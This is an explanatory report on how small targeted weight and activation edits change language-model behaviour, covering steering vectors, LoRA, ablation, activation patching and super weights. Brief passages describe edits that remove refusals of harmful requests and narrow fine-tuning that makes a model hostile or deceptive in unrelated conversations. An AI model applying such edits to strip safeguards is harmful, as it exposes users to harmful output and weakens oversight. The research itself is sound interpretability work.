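# Sensitive Components in Language Models: How Small Targeted Edits Change Behaviour

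## What a model's components are, and why a small edit can have a large effect

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of weights, but changing very few of them, or altering one direction in the model's internal activity, can change what it does on a wide range of inputs. Researchers make such edits to learn how a model works, and developers and attackers can use them to change how it behaves.

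In this report, a component is any part of a model that someone can change separately, whether a single weight or a larger structure. A component's sensitivity is how much a chosen measure of behaviour changes when the component changes by a stated amount. A behavioural shift is a change in what the model does across many inputs, not just one.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In OLMo-7B, an open model whose dimensions Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, list, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers. A layer does not replace the vector but adds to it:

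new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is the residual stream. At any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that components have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this property as central to the study of models' internal workings because it lets researchers split a computation into separate contributions. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and converts it into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

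Attention carries information from one token to another. Each layer of OLMo-7B has 32 attention heads, and each head draws on the vectors of the current and earlier tokens and adds its result to the current token's vector. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. In OLMo-7B it has 11,008 neurons per layer, each of which computes a single number from the current vector. Numbers that a model computes while processing an input are called activations, to distinguish them from its weights. A matrix called the down projection writes the neurons' results back into the residual stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that each neuron has its own row of weights in this matrix and adds that row, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. One weight in the down projection therefore controls how much one neuron adds to one of the stream's 4,096 positions. For nearly all weights this amount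 is negligible, but in some models removing a single "super weight" leaves the model unable to produce fluent text.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For its tests, the AI company Thinking Machines used a Qwen3 model of this type that has eight experts active at a time. An edit to one expert directly affects only the tokens that the router sends to it.

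Neurons and heads are convenient units because they are built into the architecture, but they may not match the separate computations a model performs. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a small model into simpler pieces and found computations spread across several attention heads. So researchers also edit directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers in a vector and may involve many neurons.

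### Editing weights and editing activations

An edit to the weights changes the stored model, so anyone who runs that copy runs the edited version until someone restores the old values. An edit to activations leaves the weights unchanged and applies only while extra code intervenes in the computation.

The most common activation edit adds a steering vector, a direction that pushes the model towards or away from some behaviour. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds its vectors by sorting a model's responses into those that show a behaviour and those that do not. It then averages the activations for each group and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream during a run strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour.

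The same direction can guide a lasting edit to the model's weights. Sun and colleagues write a change to a weight matrix as λukᵀ, where k is the direction the edit reads from its input, u is the direction it writes to the output, and λ is its strength. For an input h, the edit moves the output along u by λ times the dot product of k and h. A plain steering vector adds the same amount at every token where it is applied, whereas the amount this edit adds depends on the input and is zero when the dot product is zero.

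A change of this form is a rank-1 update. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights, but two vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 8,192 numbers in total, determine the whole update. The update is small in that it can change the matrix's output along only one direction, but it normally alters all 16,777,216 weights a little.

Developers often find such updates by training. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing a weight matrix W and training only an addition to it, called a LoRA adapter, so that the model computes with W + BA. B and A are thin matrices, and at rank 1 each is a single vector. Developers can merge the adapter into W, so that the model runs at its usual speed, and later subtract it to recover the original W. On GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 numbers, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried.

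Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* suggests that a small edit can be enough, at least in reinforcement learning, because training by rewarding successful attempts supplies little information. If each attempt supplies one bit, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supply 320,000 bits. Rank-1 adapters on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B have about 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number. In the company's tests on mathematics, training rank-1 adapters worked as well as training the full model.

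In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on worked answers reached only 83%. The size of the gain depends on the baseline. In a table of runs on harder training problems, the paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure from earlier work, and the 13-number version at 91.8%. The 13 numbers are not individual weights but set the strength of fixed patterns built from the model's own matrices. Many matrices share them, so the edit reaches a large part of the network. The size of an edit can thus mean how many numbers specify it, how many weights it alters, or how far it moves them, and the same edit can be small by one of these measures and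 large by another.

### Why the effect of an edit spreads

One reason a small edit can have a large effect is that whatever a component adds to the residual stream is available to every later layer, and those layers pass on their own altered results. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model by replacing the output of one layer at a time. A layer's direct effect is its effect on the final scores with everything else held fixed. Its total effect also includes the changes it causes in later layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, so nearly all of their influence ran through later layers.

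The model also applies the same weights at every position in the text. A neuron runs a thousand times on a thousand-token document, and an edit to its weights is present each time. The edit may not matter each time, because, as Braun and colleagues point out, networks appear not to use all their parameters on every input. If the current vector contains nothing along the direction a component reads, the component contributes nothing. An edit to a component that is active on nearly every token can therefore disrupt all of the model's output, while an edit of the same size to a component that responds to one rare subject may go unnoticed.

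Then there are thresholds. Suppose the two leading candidates for the next token have logits of 10.00 and 9.99. A model that always takes the top candidate takes the former, and an edit that lowers its logit by 0.02 makes the model take the latter. Had the gap been 6, the same edit would have changed nothing visible. (A model that samples from the softmax probabilities has no such sharp switch, but near a tie its choice is close to a coin toss anyway.)

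Rounding error is a clean test of this because it disturbs a model slightly without targeting any behaviour. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats. Depending on the model and the test, 49–100% of prompts produced different text. In one small model, 59 of 100 outputs diverged. At the steps where they diverged, the typical gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases it was exactly zero. In comparable outputs that stayed the same, the gap was about 5.9. The error that had built up inside the network did not predict which steps flipped. The size of the disturbance still affects how many outputs change, however. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that with 32-bit numbers, which round far less,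 only 2.2% of one model's outputs diverged across computing set-ups, compared with more than 90% in a 16-bit format.

Similar thresholds exist deeper inside the model. Janiak and colleagues took the internal vectors for two different prompts after the first layer and moved gradually from one to the other. For dissimilar prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The jumps were sharper in models with more training and, in the two model families they compared, in larger models. The effect of a change also depends on its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the residual vector by measured angles towards different directions. On one measure, the response differed by up to about 70-fold between the least and most responsive directions. A random change to the vector may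 therefore have almost no effect, even when a well-chosen change of the same length alters the output.

Finally, a model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated, so one changed token can change everything after it. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, 24 of the 59 diverging pairs ended at different lengths. Even a small fall in reliability compounds over a long answer. If each token has a 0.999 chance of keeping the text coherent, the chance that 200 tokens in a row do so is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. If an edit lowers the chance per token by 0.9 percentage points, to 0.99, the chance for 200 tokens falls to 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

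That calculation treats the tokens as independent, which they are not. Models can sometimes recover from an error, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that on long tasks they made more mistakes when the text already contained their own earlier mistakes, and that larger models also had this problem. When this happens, the true decline is steeper than the simple product suggests.

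A model's text can change without its behaviour changing. On a programming test, Du and colleagues found that one model produced identical text in the two number formats for only 26.2% of prompts, but its programs passed or failed alike in 97.6% of cases. On mathematics problems, the same model switched between right and wrong answers on 19% of prompts. To shift behaviour, an edit must push many outputs in the same direction, which rounding does not do.

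### Redundancy

Redundancy can limit the effect of an edit, because several components often do the same or overlapping work and losing one then changes little. The evidence comes mainly from ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average or substitute value. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that researchers could remove 70–90% of the attention heads in BERT, an early transformer, with little loss, and that a translation model kept 92% of its performance with 17% of its heads. A few of the remaining heads did essential work, so the heads were not interchangeable. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in the newer Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models, where many dispensable heads are in the deeper layers and direct most of their attention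 to the marker at the start of the text.

Other components can also make up for a loss within the same run. When McGrath and colleagues knocked out a middle attention layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. The amount restored seems to depend on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They removed heads that retrieve the name and compared models at a point where those heads had contributed 0.5 logits to the correct answer. In a model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network made up the entire loss. In one with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. This is one narrow task, and both models are small by current standards, but the result is evidence against assuming that larger networks always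 tolerate damage better.

The word "repair" may overstate what happens when other components compensate for a loss. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually reduced the signal in selected neurons, instead of deleting it all at once, while four models judged statements true or false. For 68 of the 81 later components and directions they tested, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal. Most of these had been counteracting the neurons all along and stopped when the signal was removed, so no backup component had to switch on. Even with this compensation, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of each model's effect on the verdict. A component is likely to be sensitive when much depends on it and little else can offset its loss.

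### Three kinds of large effect

One large effect an edit can have is general collapse, in which the model can no longer produce coherent text on almost any subject. Researchers usually check for this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a sample of real text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A sharp rise signals collapse, but a steady perplexity does not rule out other damage. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which perplexity missed failures on tasks that need factual knowledge. They also cite a test in which storing a model's weights less precisely degraded 18.7% of its active internal features while perplexity improved.

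A selective change alters one behaviour and leaves the others mostly unchanged. A model might stop refusing harmful requests but still solve mathematics problems as well as before. For refusals, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. A rise from 5% to 90% is a large behavioural shift even if perplexity barely changes. Researchers must also test the abilities that the edit was meant to leave intact before they can call the shift selective.

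A small edit can also change a model's character broadly. The model still writes fluently and may keep most of its skills, but its values or manner change on subjects the edit did not target. For example, a model given a narrow set of bad examples can become hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations. This change may not show up in perplexity, because the sentences remain well formed, or in a test of only the targeted behaviour. Detecting it requires testing the model on many subjects, including ones with no obvious connection to the edit.

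## How sensitivity is measured, and where the measurements mislead

The direct way to measure a component's sensitivity is to change the component, run the model again on the same inputs and compare the results. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, but only 60 after someone sets the output of one attention head to zero. For those requests and that change, the sensitivity of refusal to the head is 30 percentage points. Using other requests, or replacing the head's output with an average value instead of zero, could give a different figure for the same head.

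Counts of refusals are coarse, so researchers often measure something that changes smoothly, such as the difference between the logits of two possible answers. Another option is the loss, the quantity that training reduces, which for a language model rises and falls with perplexity.

### The cost of testing every component

Testing every weight this way takes too much computation. A network with m weights needs m + 1 runs over the test data, one with the network intact and one for each weight (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018, *SNIP*). Testing activations can take even more computation, because the same neuron may matter at one position in the text and not at another. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. At 100 runs a second, testing them all would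 take about 312 days, and the results would hold only for that prompt. Testing combinations of components is even less feasible, since a billion weights form about 500 million billion pairs.

Researchers therefore estimate the effects with little compute, rank the components by those estimates, and run the direct test only on those near the top. This procedure misses any important component that is ranked too low to be tested.

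### Estimating the effect of removing a weight

Let L(w) be the loss as a function of one weight w, with every other weight fixed. For a small change δ, the loss is close to a straight line:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gδ

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Removing the weight means setting it to zero, so δ = −w and the predicted change in the loss is −gw. The absolute value of this change, |w × g|, is the first-order score. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds g for all the weights at once, so one forward and one backward pass replace m + 1 runs.

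SNIP derives the same score differently. Lee and colleagues give each weight a switch, set to 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is removed. They let the switch take values in between and compute how fast the loss changes as the switch starts to move down from 1. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes this rate as the gradient times the weight. Lee and colleagues ignore the rate's sign, because a large change in either direction shows that the weight matters. SNIP prunes networks before training, using a single batch of about 100 examples. On small image-recognition tasks, the pruned networks trained to nearly the same accuracy as full ones.

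The first-order score, |w × gradient|, assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weight w is reduced to zero. This assumption can fail completely in a trained network. Suppose the loss is (w − 2)² and training has brought the weight to its best value, w = 2. The gradient there is 2(w − 2) = 0, so the score is |2 × 0| = 0 and the weight looks irrelevant. But removing it raises the loss from 0 to (0 − 2)² = 4.

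Adding the curvature of the loss fixes this example:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gδ + ½Hδ²

H is the second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient changes. For (w − 2)² it is 2 everywhere, and with δ = −2 the last term is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4. This equals the true increase in loss because the loss is quadratic. If the loss were (w − 2)⁴, the first and second derivatives would both be zero at w = 2 and the estimate would again be 0, although removing the weight would raise the loss by 16.

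Le Cun, Denker and Solla built a pruning method on this second-order term in the late 1980s, in *Optimal Brain Damage*. Their score for a weight is ½Hw². They assumed that training had reached a minimum, so the gradient term is zero, and that the loss is nearly quadratic. They also assumed that removing several weights raises the loss by the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. Without this last assumption, they would have needed a second derivative for every pair of weights, or about 6.5 million for their network of about 2,600 parameters. A model with 7 billion weights would need 4.9 × 10¹⁹.

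Le Cun and colleagues checked the predictions on a network that read handwritten digits. The predicted and actual losses agreed for about the first 800 parameters deleted, or 30% of the total. After that, the actual loss rose faster than predicted because higher-order terms and interactions between weights had become important. Deleting the weights with the lowest scores did much less harm than deleting the smallest weights. Deleting weights at random raised the loss too much to plot on the same graph. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) included the interactions and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

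The zero-gradient problem is worst when the measure is the training loss. The logit difference between refusing and complying with a particular request usually has a non-zero gradient even in a finished model, because training did not minimise it. The first-order score can then be informative, though it still assumes that the measure changes linearly with the size of the edit.

### Taking the inputs into account

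*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed Wanda, a pruning method that scores weights without using gradients. A weight's score is its absolute value times the norm of the input it acts on. That norm is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over a sample of text.

Suppose one weight is 0.1 and its input has a norm of 50, while another weight is 2 and its input has a norm of 1. Pruning by size alone removes the first weight. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the norm of its input, which gives 5 for the first and 2 for the second, so it removes the second. Such cases arise in practice because a few positions in large language models' internal vectors hold values about 100 times the typical size.

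Wanda's score for a weight equals the total change in the layer's output across the sample when that weight is removed. It ranks weights in the same order as Optimal Brain Damage's score, ½Hw², if the loss is half the squared error in the layer's output. The second derivative H is then the squared norm of the weight's input, so ½Hw² equals half the square of Wanda's score.

Sun and colleagues estimated the norms from 128 sequences of web text and compared weights only with others that feed the same output. They removed half the weights in the main layers of LLaMA-7B, an open model, and measured its average accuracy on seven tasks. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% when they removed the smallest weights. For LLaMA-2-70B, it fell from 67.1% to 67.0% with Wanda and to 60.9% when they removed the smallest weights.

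Wanda scores each weight by its absolute value times the norm of its input over a sample of text, so it ignores everything that happens after the layer. A large change to the layer's output can be in a direction that no later component uses, and a small change can be in one that determines the answer. The score also depends on the sample. An input that is active only on harmful requests will have a small norm on ordinary web text, so a weight that refusal depends on may score low. Wanda also scores each weight separately, which misses how weights interact. If two inputs are always equal and their weights to the same output are +3 and −3, removing either weight changes the output, but removing both changes nothing.

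### Components that cover for each other

Even the direct test can miss the opposite pattern, in which each removal is harmless alone but the combination is not. Suppose a system's output is min(1, a + b), or a + b capped at 1, with a = b = 1. The table compares this system with one whose output is a × b.

| Components present | min(1, a + b) | a × b |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| a only | 1 | 0 |
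| b only | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

In the system with the ceiling, removing either a or b alone doesn't change the output, so testing the components one at a time gives each a sensitivity of zero. The first and second derivatives are also zero, because a + b = 2 lies well inside the flat region. Yet removing both components destroys the output. In the multiplying system, removing either component lowers the output by 1. Adding the two scores predicts that removing both would lower it by 2, but the actual drop is 1.

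*Weight Patching* reports something similar in Llama-3.2-3B. When the researchers removed neurons that help the model follow an instruction to write in capital letters, performance collapsed abruptly after relatively few were gone, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Low individual scores therefore do not show that a group of components can be safely removed together.

### Activation patching

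Setting a component to zero may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Activation patching uses a value from another real run instead. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure with a prompt that asks where the Eiffel Tower is:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower.
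3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one component the activation it had in the original run.

If the model answers "Paris" again in the third run, the component carries information that matters for the answer. Researchers also use this procedure, under the name causal tracing, to look for where a model stores facts.

A common measure is the share of the lost logit difference that the patch restores. Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 in the original run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The corruption lowers the difference by 6 and the patch raises it by 3, so the patch restores half of the lost difference.

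The result of patching a component depends on whether the patch restores or corrupts it. In the earlier example of min(1, a + b), suppose a corrupted prompt sets both components to 0. Restoring either one raises the output from 0 to 1, so each appears fully responsible. Corrupting either one in the intact run changes nothing, so each appears irrelevant. Restoring a component tests whether it is enough by itself to recover the answer, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary.

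The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods, swapping the key words for others and adding random noise to the vectors that represent them. On factual prompts, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as the word swap. When the small model GPT-2 had to choose the right one of two names, the methods picked out different attention heads. With noise, one early head appeared to hurt performance, although earlier work had shown that it helps by detecting a repeated name. The noise had largely destroyed the head's normal attention pattern, so the test did not measure the head's usual effect.

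The choice of measure can also hide components. With the word swap, measuring probability revealed only one of two heads that make the correct name less likely, while measuring the logit difference revealed both. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words and using the logit difference.

### Patching by gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching replaces those runs with the same linear approximation that SNIP uses, but applies it to activations. If patching would change a component's activation by δ, the estimated effect is δ times the gradient of the measure with respect to that activation. For each pair of prompts, two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component.

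Kramár and colleagues found two ways for this estimate to miss important components. One is saturation: attention weights flatten out near 0 and 1, much as the logistic function does. Lowering the logistic function's input from 10 to −2 reduces its output from 0.99995 to 0.12, a fall of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 10, so a straight-line estimate from that point gives a fall of only 0.0005.

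Gradient-based approximations of activation patching can also be wrong because of cancellation. Suppose a component directly raises a logit by 10 and lowers it by 9 through its effect on later layers, for a true net effect of 1. If the approximation overstates the indirect part by 10%, it gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the real value. To reduce errors in the approximation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly before applying it. They also repeat the estimate with the gradient switched off through one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation. They still recommend direct activation patching for the components with the largest estimated effects.

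Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the remaining error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the component therefore cannot work. Zhang and Wang add a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H now describes how the measure curves as the patched activation changes, including all effects on later layers. Optimal Brain Damage uses the same kind of term, but this one includes interactions among the activation's values. Computing it takes one extra backward pass and does not require building the full matrix H.

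Dividing the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate also gives a warning score. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which understated the effect 4.4-fold. The head's warning score was 1.32, far above the recommended threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved the head up to 12th. In another small model, Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

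The correction can increase the error when the change in activation is large. On the task with two names in Pythia-410M, it raised the average error on the five most important components from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one lowered the error to 18%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version cut the error from 20% to 3.5% on the same task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual prompts. Zhang and Wang's method makes attribution patching more reliable, but the direct test is still necessary.

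### Fitting a model to many random ablations

COAR (component attribution via regression) tests components in groups. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced it in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They set a random few per cent of a model's components to zero, record the output for a given input, and repeat this tens of thousands of times with different random sets. They then fit a linear formula that gives each component a score and predicts the output as a constant plus the scores of the components not set to zero. A component's score estimates how much it adds to the output, averaged over many states of the rest of the model.

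They measure the output as the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. For GPT-2, they divided the weights into 64,512 components, each a single vector of weights, and ran 200,000 ablations, each removing a random 2.5% of the components (about 1,600). They checked the scores by using them to predict the output for new random sets of removed components, then computed the correlation between predicted and actual outputs. The correlation averaged 0.89 when they removed 1% of the components, 0.85 at 2.5% and 0.83 at 5%.

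The experiment on Phi-2, a larger model, used yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. It covered 55,552 components, each a block of ten weight vectors, and 100,000 ablations. The average correlation between the linear formula's predictions and the actual output was 0.66 when 1% or 2.5% of the components were removed and 0.58 at 5%. A correlation of 0.66 means the formula accounts for only about 44% of the variation in the output, though that is still useful for ranking components.

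Shah and colleagues compared COAR with simpler methods on image classifiers. When they removed a random 5% of the 22,720 components in one classifier, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the real outputs. Adding up the effects of removing components one at a time gave a correlation of 0.34, and adding up gradient-based estimates gave 0.17. One-at-a-time removal measures each individual effect exactly, so its lower correlation must come from adding the effects together.

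COAR is better at finding backups, but how much better depends on the number of components it removes in each run. Take min(1, a + b) again and suppose that each component is absent from a random half of the runs. The output is always 1 when a is present and averages 0.5 when a is absent, because b is then there half the time. COAR therefore scores both a and b at 0.5. If each component is absent from only 2.5% of the runs, the output averages 0.975 when a is absent, and each score falls to 0.025. Removing more components at once exposes more of these backups but moves the model further from its normal operation. Ablation shifts the activations that later components receive, and the scores describe the effects of that shift. Shah and colleagues stress that ablation does not truly remove a component.

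### How the task changes a component's role

A head can strongly affect later components and still make little difference to the answer. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) measured these effects separately, calling a head's effect on later components its influence and its effect on the answer its importance. Each of their prompts lists which of three links exist between points A, B and C, then asks either whether there is a path from A through B to C or whether there is a direct link from A to C. The two versions of a prompt differ only in the question.

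One study examined three attention heads at increasing depths in each model and one later point in the residual stream. To measure a head's influence, the researchers pushed its output two standard deviations in each direction along a line associated with the task and recorded how far each later site moved per unit of push. To measure a site's importance, they replaced its activations with their average over reference prompts and recorded how much the correct answer's lead in logits fell.

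In tests on five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, influence changed with the question. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on the third rose from 0.0107 for the path question to 0.0238 for the direct-link question, while its influence on the later point in the residual stream fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346. The first head's influence on the second changed sign.

Importance also changed with the question in the four models where the researchers compared it with influence. To measure how much each property changed, they treated its values as a vector and measured the angle between the vectors for the two questions. The angle for influence was larger in all four models, by between 0.8 and 30 degrees. But the point in the residual stream, through which nearly everything passes, made up 97.8–99.95% of the squared length of the importance vector, which kept the angle for importance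 small. With only the three heads included, the angle for influence was larger in two of the models and smaller in the other two. The experiment supports the claim that both properties depend on the task, but not a general rule about which depends on it more.

In a further test on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, Mohapatra and Bassett changed the model's task by adding a vector to its early activations, so that it answered a question about a different link from the one in the prompt. The answer switched in all 512 cases where the two questions had opposite answers, and random edits left every answer unchanged. In Gemma, the third head's responses shifted almost entirely to the new link, so the head was clearly involved in the new task. But the answer hardly depended on that head alone, since returning it to its original output undid only 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer. Sensitivity figures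 should therefore be reported with the task, because the same head may have a different role when the model answers another question about the same text.

### Patching weights between two versions of a model

High importance in activation patching does not show that training wrote a behaviour into a component's own weights. The component may only pass on a signal that earlier layers produced. *Weight Patching* separates these cases by comparing a base model with a version that has had further training. The researchers keep the input fixed, copy one component's weights from the trained version into the base model and measure how much of the difference between the models this restores:

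share restored = (patched − base) / (trained − base)

*Weight Patching* applies the formula to instruction following. The score measures how closely an internal vector aligns with a direction the researchers found by comparing runs with and without the instruction. If the base model scores 0.20, the trained model 0.80 and the patched model 0.35, the component's weights restore 0.15 of the 0.60 difference, or a quarter.

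For the instruction to write in capitals, activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed more to neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little, while restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The researchers conclude that the neurons help create the signal and the heads gather and route it. This suggests that someone who looks only at activations could choose the wrong components when editing weights.

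Weight patching also has a gradient shortcut, which multiplies the difference in each weight by its gradient and sums the results over the component. Testing all the neurons of Llama-2-13B directly took about 1.8 million seconds, or 20 days, while the shortcut took 28 seconds. The shortcut can produce a shortlist, but its top 1,000 neurons included only 49% of those the direct test chose for Llama-2-13B, compared with 80% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

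The method needs two models with the same architecture, and further training usually changes many behaviours besides the one under study. A component may also affect the behaviour only together with others that changed during the same training. Suppose a behaviour depends on a × b, with a = b = 0 in the base model and a = b = 1 in the further-trained model. Copying either value into the base model gives 0 and copying both gives 1, so patching one component at a time would miss both.

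### Controls

Before researchers can claim that a behaviour depends on particular components, they need to show that changing other components does not have the same effect. The basic control is to change an equal number of random components of the same kind, preferably from the same layers, since layers differ in how much damage they pass on. One random set is not enough, because changing it may have an unusually small effect. Even with 19 random sets, a chosen set that was no different from a random one would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect.

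The control should also match the size of the change. Ten selected neurons may have much larger activations than ten random ones, so comparing their effects would partly measure size. When Mohapatra and Bassett altered the activations that represent a fact, they made controls by shuffling the numbers in the added vector and randomly flipping their signs. These controls have the same length as the original vector but point in unrelated directions. For a steering vector, a stricter control is a vector built from an unrelated contrast between prompts, because its direction also corresponds to something the model represents.

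Researchers also need to test the edit on inputs they did not use to choose the components. The highest of many noisy scores is almost certain to look impressive. If 10,000 components have no real effect and the measurement error follows a bell curve, the top score will typically lie nearly four standard deviations above zero. New inputs show whether the effect is still there, and some should differ from the originals in wording or style. Shah and colleagues, for example, used COAR to make an image classifier forget the class "chain-link fence" by removing eight of its 22,720 components. They then tested the edited model on sketches, a type of image they had not used to find the edit. Accuracy on fences fell from 54.9% to 27.5%, while average accuracy over all classes stayed at 24.5%.

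Any claim that an edit is selective needs a test of the model's other abilities, and accuracy over all classes served as that test. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues removed 26 components from a classifier of celebrity photographs. Accuracy on the group it had classified worst rose from 47% to 85%, but accuracy on the whole test set fell by 5%, a drop they would have missed by testing only that group. For language models, suitable tests include perplexity, factual questions, mathematics and programming, as well as behaviours close to the target. For instance, an edit meant to reduce refusals of harmful requests should not change how the model answers harmless ones.

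An edit needs to be tested at several sizes. In min(1, a + b), where a + b starts at 2, multiplying both components by 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5 changes nothing, but multiplying them by 0.4 lowers the output to 0.8. Someone who tried only the milder edits would wrongly conclude that the output does not depend on a and b. An edit strong enough to make a model incoherent, however, will change almost any behaviour. Researchers can look for a range in which the target behaviour changes and the rest of the model still works by comparing edits to the selected components with edits to random controls, and testing other abilities, at each size.

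## A single weight whose removal destroys fluent text

Nearly every weight in a language model can be changed on its own without noticeable effect. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found an exception in Llama-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. When they set this one weight, which they called a super weight, to zero, the model produced gibberish.

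The super weight is large, but some other weights in the model are larger. For comparison, Yu and colleagues kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 other weights with the largest absolute values.

| Edit to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Remove the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Remove 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

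Perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211, an increase of about 214-fold, or a little over two orders of magnitude, though the paper describes it as three. Accuracy fell unevenly across tests. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. On PIQA, where the model chooses between two answers, it fell from 78.7% to 59.9%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

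Most of the other models Yu and colleagues examined have between one and three super weights. Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. All of them are in down projections and most are in early layers, although OLMo-7B has one in the 25th of its 32 layers. When a Llama or OLMo model has several super weights, they all write to the same position in the residual stream. Training a model to follow instructions did not move its super weights in the versions the researchers checked.

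### How one weight affects the whole text

Llama-7B's super weight is in the third layer, where it sets how much neuron 7,003 adds to position 3,968 of the residual stream. In models of this type, a neuron computes two numbers from the current vector, passes one through a smooth threshold, and multiplies the two. Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied this step in Llama-2-7B in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). In the neurons that produce the model's most extreme values, both numbers measure the vector's alignment with nearly the same direction, and the threshold has almost no effect. The activation therefore grows with the square of that alignment. An unusually large weight in the down projection then multiplies the result.

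A super weight produces a massive activation, a value in the residual stream that can be thousands of times the typical size. Yu and colleagues call a massive activation produced this way a "super activation". Removing the super weight from Llama-7B reduced the model's super activation by 75%.

Only a few tokens in a text trigger a massive activation, chiefly the first. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same transformation to it whatever text follows. This transformation turns the token's vector towards the trigger direction. Sun and colleagues found that in seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced a massive activation when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce one.

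The residual stream carries the value onward almost unchanged, because middle layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller at the same position. One or a few late layers then roughly cancel the value by adding another of about the same size and the opposite sign.

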